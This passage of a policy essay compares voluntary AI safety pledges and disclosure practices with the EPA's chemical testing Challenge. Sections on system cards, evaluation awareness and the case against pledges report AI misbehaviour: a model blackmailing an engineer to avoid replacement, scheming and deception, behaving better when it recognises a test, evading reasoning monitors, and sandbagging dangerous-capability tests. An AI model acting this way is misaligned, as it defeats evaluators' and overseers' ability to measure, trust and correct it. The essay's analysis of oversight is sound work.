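The Seoul pledge went further than the White House one because it attached a consequence to a test result. In a typical framework, a developer names a capability, such as giving real help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If the model has or might have that capability, the developer must add stronger safeguards before release, and must withhold the model if it can't add them. But the developer sets the threshold, designs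 the test and decides whether the model has reached the threshold.

Governments could not enforce the promise to publish a framework either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a report card on leading developers, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published one more than a year after the deadline. The index's reviewers also told Mistral to publish a full framework.

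The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their published frameworks by diluting or dropping pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a company that stops alone loses ground and may leave the lead to a less careful competitor. But if every developer waits for the others, nobody stops, and the pledge has no effect in the situation it was written for. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings to mean that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

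The institute's reviewers also found that some frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. They recommended, for instance, that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its internal safety advisory group.

### What the compliance scores measure

Three studies have scored companies on testing and disclosure. They differ in whether they count tests companies ran or only what companies published.

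| Study | Companies | Criteria | Average result | Tests done or tests disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 16 signatories | 30 yes-or-no indicators from the White House text | 53% | Disclosed |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 9 | 37 indicators, graded by seven experts | About 1.3 out of 4.3, a D+ | Both, though mostly from public evidence |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | 13 | 100 indicators of transparency | 40 out of 100 | Disclosed |

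Wang and colleagues took their 30 indicators word for word from the White House commitments. For each indicator, a company got a point if it had published enough evidence by December 31, 2024 that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76 percent). They blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams.

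OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple got only 4 points, but it had signed five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that joined in September 2023.

The results on testing were weaker than the averages suggest. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed evidence of red-teaming that covered all the risks in the White House text. They were also the only two with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute assess their models. By contrast, all 16 companies had published something about what their models could do, which also helps promote the models.

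Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce audio or images, yet each got full marks on the commitment to label such content. Leaving out those eight scores lowers the overall average from 53 to 50 percent. The paper gives two averages for how well companies protect their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model: 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. Only the 17 percent figure matches the individual scores. Three companies met two of the three indicators, two met one, and eleven met none, for a total of 8 points out of 48.

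The study's main limitation is that companies had promised to publish information only under the sixth commitment. A zero on any other commitment can mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted but did not disclose it. The 1997 count of missing chemical tests had the same ambiguity. A point also does not show that the work was good. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show completion and require companies to report on their progress, for example after six months.

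The AI Safety Index comes closer to judging the tests themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for limits on advanced AI, collected public documents and companies' answers to a survey up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas. The Future of Life Institute published these grades, among others:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
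|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

Eight of the nine companies got a higher grade for sharing information than for assessing risk, and Meta got the same grade for both. The experts therefore marked companies down for inadequacies in the assessments they could see, as well as for secrecy. They credited OpenAI with a relatively broad set of tests and good use of outside testers, and criticised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for having no data on whether its models could automate AI research.

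These grades are expert opinion, not measurements. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the seven disagreed. At least two of them lead organisations that campaign on AI risk. Their judgement may still be right, but a small change in a company's grade between editions means little.

The third study, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reported that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40, but many of the criteria had also been rewritten. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the 2025 edition set stricter standards for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. These changes made a lower average likely even if no company had become more secretive. Stanford HAI's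 *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* singles out Meta's fall from 60 to 31. The addition of new companies doesn't affect that comparison, but the new criteria could still account for some of the fall.

The transparency index also covers much more than safety tests, including training data, computing power and how people use the models. A company that publishes excellent safety tests could still lose points for hiding the source of its training data. Fully describing a poor test could also earn a company points.

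### System cards that arrived late, or never

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, though it called the model its most intelligent so far. Google explained the missing card by telling TechCrunch, a technology news site, that the release was "experimental", and said it had already run safety tests and red-teaming. A short model card followed in mid-April, about three weeks after the public began using the model. Outside experts told TechCrunch that the card had too little detail to show whether Google was keeping its commitments.

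If Google's account is accurate, it had done the tests and only the disclosure was late. But the label "experimental" made little difference to the risk, because people could already use the model. If a company can postpone its report by calling a model experimental, it can decide when its promise applies.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI already had stronger models, so this explanation fits the wording of both the July and September versions of the White House commitments. It fits their purpose less well, since developers built products on GPT-4.1 and its users had the same interest in knowing how it behaved as users of a stronger model. In May, OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new evaluations web page.

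xAI could not use that explanation for Grok 4, which it presented in July 2025 as the most intelligent model in the world. It published no safety report at the launch. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but it did not release the results at the time. Its model card was dated August 20, six weeks after the launch. xAI had not signed the White House commitments of 2023, but it had signed the ones in Seoul.

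Anthropic showed in the same period that a company could publish on time. It released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on May 22, 2025, with a system card of about 120 pages. The card reported that, in a fictional scenario, Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It also reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic said it had since fixed much of the problem.

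A report can be long and published on time without adequately supporting its conclusions. In 2026, Anthropic also began publishing risk reports, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reviewed the February edition's section on the danger that a model might automate research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. The reviewers could reach this conclusion because Anthropic had given them non-public material, which readers of a system card do not get.

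### Models that recognise a test

Even a complete report can be misleading if the model recognized the test and behaved differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. They often detect it in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for example in a comment that the scenario looks artificial.

Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that in about 13 percent of the conversations in an automated audit, the model said it suspected it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside the model that seemed to represent the idea of being tested, it misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

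The problem has continued in newer models. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of ordinary situations, recognises a share r of its tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The tests then show misbehaviour at a rate of

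b × (1 − r).

A model might misbehave 10 percent of the time when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises half of the tests, the developer measures a misbehaviour rate of 5 percent. If it recognises nine out of ten, the developer measures 1 percent, and the model looks ten times safer than it is. Real models are less consistent than this, and some may behave worse when they think a scenario is fake. The developer also cannot directly observe how many tests a model recognises, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

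In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research gives three reasons not to rely on tests of a finished model. One is evaluation awareness. The others are that a model can do harm inside the company before release, and that many risks depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. An outsider who receives the final model shortly before launch cannot examine these last two. Apollo argues that evaluators need to work inside the company with an employee's access.

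### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on September 12 that his company would do the same. At the end of the month, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on what he calls "super intelligence". Its terms include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it so.

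Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a six-member METR team had begun to receive access like that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

The value of this arrangement depends on who controls the conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

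Two METR reviews from the following weeks show how the terms had changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to block their review or redact any part of it. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

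For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR received a private version of the report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then, a judgement for which Anthropic's report alone would have given readers little basis.

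Redaction has already limited what others can check. In November, the chair of a British House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on AI research and development at the company. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. In a reply dated December 4, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full version because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White (2026) conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

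The reason for withholding the details is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to any competitor. But withholding them means Parliament has to trust METR's summary of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering four organisations, which it announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined task:

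- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are examining whether models try to undermine the company's controls, and whether anyone would notice.
- **Transluce** has a six-week pilot in which it reviews how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results.
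- **Goodfire** is studying the models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo has described its terms in more detail than the other assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes those terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

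Apollo also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells its team unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a monitoring system was off for a week, for example, Apollo could perhaps verify this from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits an essential part of the agreement. The right matters because it lets readers see where evidence is missing, even when Apollo cannot supply it.

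The pilot offers less than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agreed, though he praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily. An evaluator with an employee's access can follow an unexpected lead into another team's work, while one with a fixed task needs the company's permission to do so.

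| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | What the developer can do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic, older terms | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Block it or redact any part |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Access like an employee's | Require certain redactions, but not block it |
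| Four assessors inside OpenAI | Material needed for each agreed task | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

Evaluators' financial ties are a further difficulty. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but it acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. Accenture, a consultancy, is another of Anthropic's evaluators, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the technology it is assessing. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

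### Which promises have become law

California has gone furthest in turning developers' promises to publish into legal duties. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. The report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies must normally tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

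Under this law, a large developer can no longer release its strongest new model weeks before publishing the card. But the developer still writes its own framework and may weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore would not have stopped companies from dropping their pledges to pause. It also does not require an outside audit.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

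Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them (including by adversarial testing), reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later through fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Companies give most of the detailed evidence to the regulator, not the public, so officials may learn of a poor test that never appears in a system card.

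The prospect of enforcement seems to have had some effect before anyone paid a fine. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

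## How far the chemical record applies to AI pledges

The Challenge is fairly good evidence of what companies submit first after promising safety data, what they put off, and what they do when nobody can make them finish. It is much weaker evidence of what AI test results are worth, because a good study of a chemical can stay useful for decades, while a test of an AI model may be out of date after the next update.

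### Earlier comparisons of chemical and AI regulation

In *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), Leigh Dodds applied the EU's REACH law to AI as a thought experiment. Companies would register AI systems built for well-defined uses such as facial recognition, test them by agreed protocols, and share data and costs. Dodds doubted that many AI uses had similar enough data needs to make sharing worthwhile. There is more reason for doubt with general-purpose models. Two companies that sell the same glycol ether can rely on one animal study, but OpenAI cannot use Google's tests of Gemini to show that GPT is safe. Developers could still share the cost of designing the tests.

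*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) deals with models that companies use internally before releasing them, and borrows from EPA's rules for new chemicals. A manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical with a few customers can apply for an exemption from the usual notice to EPA. The manufacturer must submit all its existing health and environmental data and state the maximum amount it will make, how many people may receive the chemical and how many may be exposed to it. The paper proposes similar limits on which staff may use a powerful new model. It also recommends testing the model beforehand for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The chemical rule is law, but AI companies would set these limits themselves.

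In one way, AI models are more like new chemicals than the old chemicals in the Challenge, since developers release new models every few months. But about half of the notices for new chemicals contained no test data. A similar notice requirement for AI models would produce little evidence unless it specified which results to include.

The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* begins with PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals. Around 1961, DuPont toxicologists realised that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and the company suppressed the evidence. The essay also gives reasons for caution about the analogy. The number of chemicals is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying, and a minor change to a model can alter how safe it is. Restricting a system that produces text also raises questions of free expression that restricting a solvent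 does not.

For a journal issue on lessons for AI, law professor Cary Coglianese studied environmental "soft law", meaning standards and programmes that governments cannot directly enforce. According to Penn Law's *Prof. Coglianese assesses environmental soft law as a governance strategy* (2021), he concluded that soft law has much appeal but that decision makers should be aware of its limits.

Dodds and the two works on internal use and PFAS draw on chemical law, not on the Challenge. The part-by-part comparison below is an inference from the two records and does not appear in any of these sources.

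### The parts of the Challenge and their AI counterparts

| Part of the Challenge | Closest AI counterpart | Does the AI evidence fit the chemical pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed minimum data set | Five risk areas in the White House commitments, with no set tests | Yes: nobody can count the missing tests |
| Fixed list of products | None in the pledges | Yes: companies decide which models count |
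| Named commitments with dates | Safety frameworks due by February 2025 | Mostly: many plans appeared, and some companies later weakened them |
| Public review before testing | None; some outside reviewers see private material | Partly: reviewers find problems, but there are few reviews |
| Outside tracker | Scorecards by researchers and a nonprofit | Yes |
| Credible fallback | State and European laws | Too early to tell |

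OECD governments had agreed on a minimum data set well before the Challenge began, so EPA could count how many chemicals fell short, but people could still disagree about the results. *Strategies for Closing the Chemical Data Gap* (Applegate and Baer, 2006) reports that the CMA read its own 1998 study as finding full screening data for 47 percent of chemicals, while others read it as showing that 91 percent lacked a complete public set.

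AI developers do not have even a disputed list of basic tests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, found four recurring measures. One is a safety framework, which does not specify a common set of results. Without such a set, researchers can probably score companies' openness but not count missing tests. The three AI scorecards are consistent with this, since none gives the number of basic tests a particular model lacks.

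The Challenge also separated supplying data from judging it. Companies provided hazard data and EPA assessed it, which Denison considers one of the program's strengths because it avoided long arguments over risk before anything became public. The PFAS essay traces a similar principle to a 1983 National Research Council report known as the Red Book, which distinguished estimating a risk from deciding what to do about it. AI developers usually do both, since they choose the tests, set the threshold and decide whether to release the model. The essay warns that it is often unclear how much the choice of test determined the conclusion.

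Anyone could use the Challenge's list to check whether a chemical had a sponsor, and EDF used it to identify 265 that had none. AI pledges instead describe a class of models, and each company decides which of its models qualify. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, so neither company published a report at launch. *AI Model Registries* (2024), which cites the European agency's guide to REACH, proposes registries of models. A registry would need a rule for adding models automatically, such as California's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. The Challenge's list covered chemicals that were high-volume in 1990, and by 2002 another 735 had become high-volume. A fixed list of AI models would become outdated much faster.

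The Challenge's deadlines worked better for plans than for results. On its direct route, sponsors submitted test plans for 97 percent of their chemicals but final data for only 54 percent. The safety frameworks promised at Seoul resemble test plans, because they describe what a company intends to do. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists frameworks that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published around the February 2025 summit, and an updated one from Google DeepMind. A framework is harder to follow once a test goes badly or a competitor pulls ahead, and by 2026 several developers had weakened theirs.

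A chemical sponsor could miss its deadline, but it could not change which data were required, because the OECD had defined the data set. AI developers write their own frameworks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites Anthropic's May 2025 policy revision, which outside observers saw as weakening several commitments. No outside body could object, demand reasons or impose consequences. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their reasons for such changes, but developers can still make the changes.

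Public review before testing has no real AI counterpart. Under the Challenge, outsiders had 120 days to criticise a test plan while the sponsor could still change it. EPA alone found that more than half of the plans needed, or might need, more work. Outsiders would probably find problems in AI developers' safety cases too, and METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but a single critical review is weak evidence of how common such problems are.

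A 120-day comment period before every release would take up much of a model's commercial life. Developers could instead invite comments once on a standard set of tests and use those tests for several models. Publishing the test method did not make the results less reliable for chemicals, but AI developers would have to keep the exact questions private, because a model trained on them can score well without being safe.

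The evidence on AI pledges matches the chemical record most closely on tracking. Academics and the Future of Life Institute have done much of the tracking for AI pledges, as EDF did for the Challenge. EDF's tracker was more useful in one respect, because it recorded whether a particular document had arrived, while the institute mainly publishes grades that depend on its experts' judgement. Denison concluded that any voluntary programme should commit at the start to tracking and to paying for it. Because there are so few leading AI developers, a public table of models, release dates and report dates would cost little to maintain.

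The threat of test rules helped EPA recruit sponsors, but the agency had ordered no tests on unsponsored ("orphan") chemicals by the time final data were due. If AI developers respond in the same way, they will publish frameworks as a law approaches, then put less into them if nobody enforces it. Several did update their frameworks before the Californian and European deadlines, but it will take a few years of enforcement to test whether their effort then declines. The AI laws have an advantage in that they apply to every developer above a threshold, including those that volunteered, whereas EPA aimed its rules at companies that had not volunteered.

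### Differences that weaken the comparison

More than 400 companies joined the Challenge, and 16 signed the White House commitments. The smaller group is easier to monitor. An AI developer also cannot wait for a competitor to test its model, as a chemical company could when another company made the same solvent. But each refusal matters more with only a few of the strongest models than with 2,800 chemicals, because the missing report could be the one on the most dangerous product on the market. Developers may also fear losing their lead if they stop to test, which was less of a worry for companies selling an established solvent.

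Small, concentrated industries have sometimes policed themselves well. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, studied aviation and nuclear power, where industry consortia have been key to improving safety. Both industries also have regulators that can ground aircraft or shut down reactors, so their success does not show that voluntary initiatives would work without a regulator.

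The speed of change probably matters most. A 2003 study by the sponsor of benzene phosphinic acid produced a result close to one from 1981. If a chemical stays on the market for fifty years, a file that arrives two and a half years late is still useful for 95 percent of that time. Suppose an AI model is widely used for six months before a successor replaces it. A report that arrives six weeks late, as Grok 4's did, misses about a quarter of the period in which it could have helped users.

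Rapid change also makes it harder to reuse old results. Chemical sponsors could use read-across, though reviewers disputed 45 percent of the categories they examined. A similar inference, that a new AI model is safe because the previous one was, is harder to justify. A stronger model is outside the tested range, like a chemical with a longer carbon chain than any in the category, and developers have no measure of similarity as dependable as chain length.

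AI testers also lack a good theory of what a test result implies. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) compares AI tests with car crash tests. Engineers understand the forces in a crash well enough to infer that a car that withstands one at 100 kilometres an hour should withstand one at any lower speed. A model that behaves well on one set of questions may behave badly on others, and nobody knows which variables matter.

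Toxicology is somewhere between the two. A study in rats can identify which organ a chemical damages and a dose that does no visible harm, but applying the result to people at much lower doses requires assumptions, and the PFAS essay notes that different assumptions can change the estimated risk by orders of magnitude. Regulators still agreed on screening tests, so AI developers do not need a complete theory before they agree on a minimum set of tests, though they would need to describe that set as modestly as the OECD described SIDS.

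Unlike a chemical, an AI model may also behave differently because someone is testing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* adds that a scheming model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which would make it look less capable than it is. The Challenge's reviewers worried about whether the company was being candid, but they did not have to deal with this problem, so the Challenge offers no lessons about it.

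The last difference is that AI developers run many tests for their own purposes. A solvent maker could sell its product for decades without studying reproductive toxicity, but an AI developer needs to know whether its new model works better than the last. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues examined had published something about their models' capabilities, though only two showed evidence of red-teaming across all the promised risks. Unpublished results may therefore account for more of the AI gap than of the chemical gap. Publishing existing results is easier than running missing tests, but developers who already have results have more room to choose which ones the public sees.

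### The case for voluntary pledges

The main argument for soft law is speed. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* says that a US agency often takes more than a year to finalize a proposed rule. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*, law professor Gary Marchant borrows Churchill's remark about democracy to suggest that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others. He acknowledges in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the lack of direct enforcement is a core weakness, but expects soft law to fill the governance gap in the short term.

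The Challenge supports this argument. EPA took more than five years to finalise its first rule, which covered 17 chemicals. After the first round of sign-ups in 1999, the Environmental Defense Fund's Karen Florini said the commitments amounted to "nearly 20 years' worth of progress" at the earlier pace. She was counting promises, many of which companies broke. Even so, 959 chemicals had final data by July 2007, or about 110 a year, compared with roughly 16 a year in the first six years of the OECD programme. But the OECD's files had gone through a fuller review, so the gain in useful information was smaller than the difference in speed.

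Brookings' argument for soft law is weaker for the most powerful models. Brookings says that government regulation has an important role where failures could be especially harmful, as with self-driving cars, and that soft law suits the many uses with lower stakes. Someone who believes that a frontier model could help build a biological weapon can therefore accept Brookings' argument and still want a law.

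Pledges can also help governments learn what to require. *Soft Law and Nanotechnology* (2012) calls this the "precursive function" of soft law and cites an EPA programme that collected data on nanoscale materials from volunteers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) similarly describes AI self-regulation as an important first step, but says governments will need to set standards and make sure companies meet them. This has already happened to some extent. Companies voluntarily promised safety frameworks in 2024, and California required them of large developers from 2026.

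CSIS found that modest laws that mirror what companies already do have passed, while the most demanding proposals have not. But if lawmakers copy a framework that lets the developer choose its own threshold, the law will have the same weakness.

The chemical record most strongly supports a narrower argument, that pledges are good at getting companies to disclose existing results. By July 2004, sponsors had submitted summaries of 6,801 unpublished studies without EPA having to order any of them. AI developers hold many internal test results, and publishing them costs far less than running new tests. Some results would help attackers or competitors, so companies would need to withhold them or give them only to a regulator.

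### The case against

Critics of voluntary programmes worry most about selective disclosure. Suppose a dangerous ability shows up in half of all runs of a test, because small changes in the instructions affect the result. A single run will look clean half the time. A developer that runs the test five times and publishes only a clean run will have at least one to publish with probability

1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97.

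Readers cannot discover this by checking the published run, however carefully. Reviewers in the Challenge had the same problem with any study that a sponsor left out. A developer may publish bad news voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it reported that Claude Opus 4 often attempted blackmail in a fictional scenario, but that example does not show how often developers leave it out.

Applegate and Baer propose a remedy that would also suit AI. Companies that want to use a study's results in regulation would have to give notice when they start it, so that they could not conceal an unfavourable study. Applegate and Baer would also deny federal aid to universities whose scientists sign contracts that let a sponsor block publication. An AI developer could register each important safety test with an outside body before running it. Routine tests would have to be exempt, or the register would fill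 with thousands of trivial entries.

Another objection is that reputation alone cannot enforce a promise that outsiders cannot check. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that some methods of verifying how companies run their models need a trusted third party, which self-regulation does not provide if the regulated companies set and enforce the standards. The paper allows that an industry group could create independent auditors or accredited laboratories. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* similarly argues that letting the government look at a model is a review, while accountability also requires standards, independent evaluation and a way to judge conduct against promises. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for industries, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Challenge supports it. EPA reviewed most of the test plans,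 and sponsors still refused about half of the extra tests it requested.

Defenders of pledges can reply that the evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI provide some of the missing independence. This improves on the Challenge, in which outside reviewers relied on the sponsors' summaries. But the companies still decide whether to let evaluators in and negotiate the scope of their access.

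Missed deadlines are harder to defend for AI than for chemicals, because a late report may describe a model that people have stopped using. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) also warns that voluntary commitments need political continuity and that, without enforceable standards, companies can signal safety while doing little. The Challenge had a version of the continuity problem, since the Clinton administration threatened to issue test rules but the deadlines for data came under the next administration.

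The most serious charge against voluntary pledges is that they delay legislation. According to Denison, by 2007 the ACC was using the unfinished programme to argue that the data gap had closed for effectively all chemicals in commerce, including the tens of thousands that the Challenge had never covered. Congress did not rewrite EPA's testing powers until 2016, almost 18 years after the Challenge began. But it had also left them unchanged for the 22 years before the Challenge, so the programme may have had little to do with the delay.

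AI legislation has moved faster than chemical legislation did. California's law took effect two and a half years after the first White House commitments, and the EU's duties for the most capable models applied even earlier. This suggests that pledges don't always block laws, but they may still have weakened these ones, since companies could present their existing practice as the reasonable standard.

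### Whether testing creates liability

A company may avoid testing because it fears what it will learn. Applegate and Baer argue that US tort law, the law of civil claims for injury, "makes ignorance the rational choice for producers" of chemicals. The injured person usually has to prove that the chemical caused the disease, which is difficult if nobody has studied the chemical.

In a hypothetical case, a product has a hidden defect that will cause $100 million of harm and would cost $20 million to repair. If nobody tests the product, the victims have a 10 percent chance of proving their case, so the company expects to pay $10 million. If the company tests the product, finds the defect and repairs it, it pays $20 million plus the cost of the test. If it finds the defect and sells the product anyway, the victims can use its study as evidence, which raises their chance of winning to 60 percent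 and the company's expected payment to $60 million. Not testing is therefore cheapest for the company, even though a $20 million repair would prevent $100 million of harm.

The result depends on how easily victims can win without the company's study. If their chance is 50 percent, ignorance costs the company $50 million, and an inexpensive test followed by a repair becomes the better choice. Applegate and Baer's proposed reform would have this effect because victims could establish an initial case without proving causation if the company could not show that it had minimal safety data. The company would then have to answer that case.

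Victims of some AI harms are better placed to show what happened than people exposed to an untested chemical. A user who received dangerous medical advice may have a record of the whole conversation, so a developer that skipped its tests could not easily claim that there was no evidence of what the model did. Other harms would be much harder to trace. If a group used several models, textbooks and its own experts to make a weapon, it might be impossible to show how much one model had contributed. Developers therefore probably have the strongest incentive to remain ignorant about the catastrophic risks that the pledges emphasise.

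Testing can also protect a developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in tort and that transparency lowers liability for responsible developers. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care can look at what others in the industry do. Once most leading developers have promised to test for a danger, a developer that did not will find it harder to defend its conduct as reasonable. A company that tested, found a problem and fixed it can use its records as a defence. The records are most damaging when the company found the problem and released the model without fixing it.

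This gives pledges some legal effect even though no regulator can enforce them. It could also make companies more careful about what they promise, since a vague commitment is harder to use against them in court. This argument about incentives does not establish that any AI developer has skipped a test out of fear of being sued. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2022) criticises AI policy for neglecting liability and licensing as tools for managing risk. The chemical case suggests combining them, because liability works better when the law also requires a minimum set of tests, so that a company cannot protect itself by having no test results on file.

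### Old chemical studies and unpublished AI tests

Chemical sponsors had another reason to keep unfavourable studies private, because submitting an old one could reveal that they had broken TSCA's duty to report substantial risks. EPA addressed this in its October 1999 letter.

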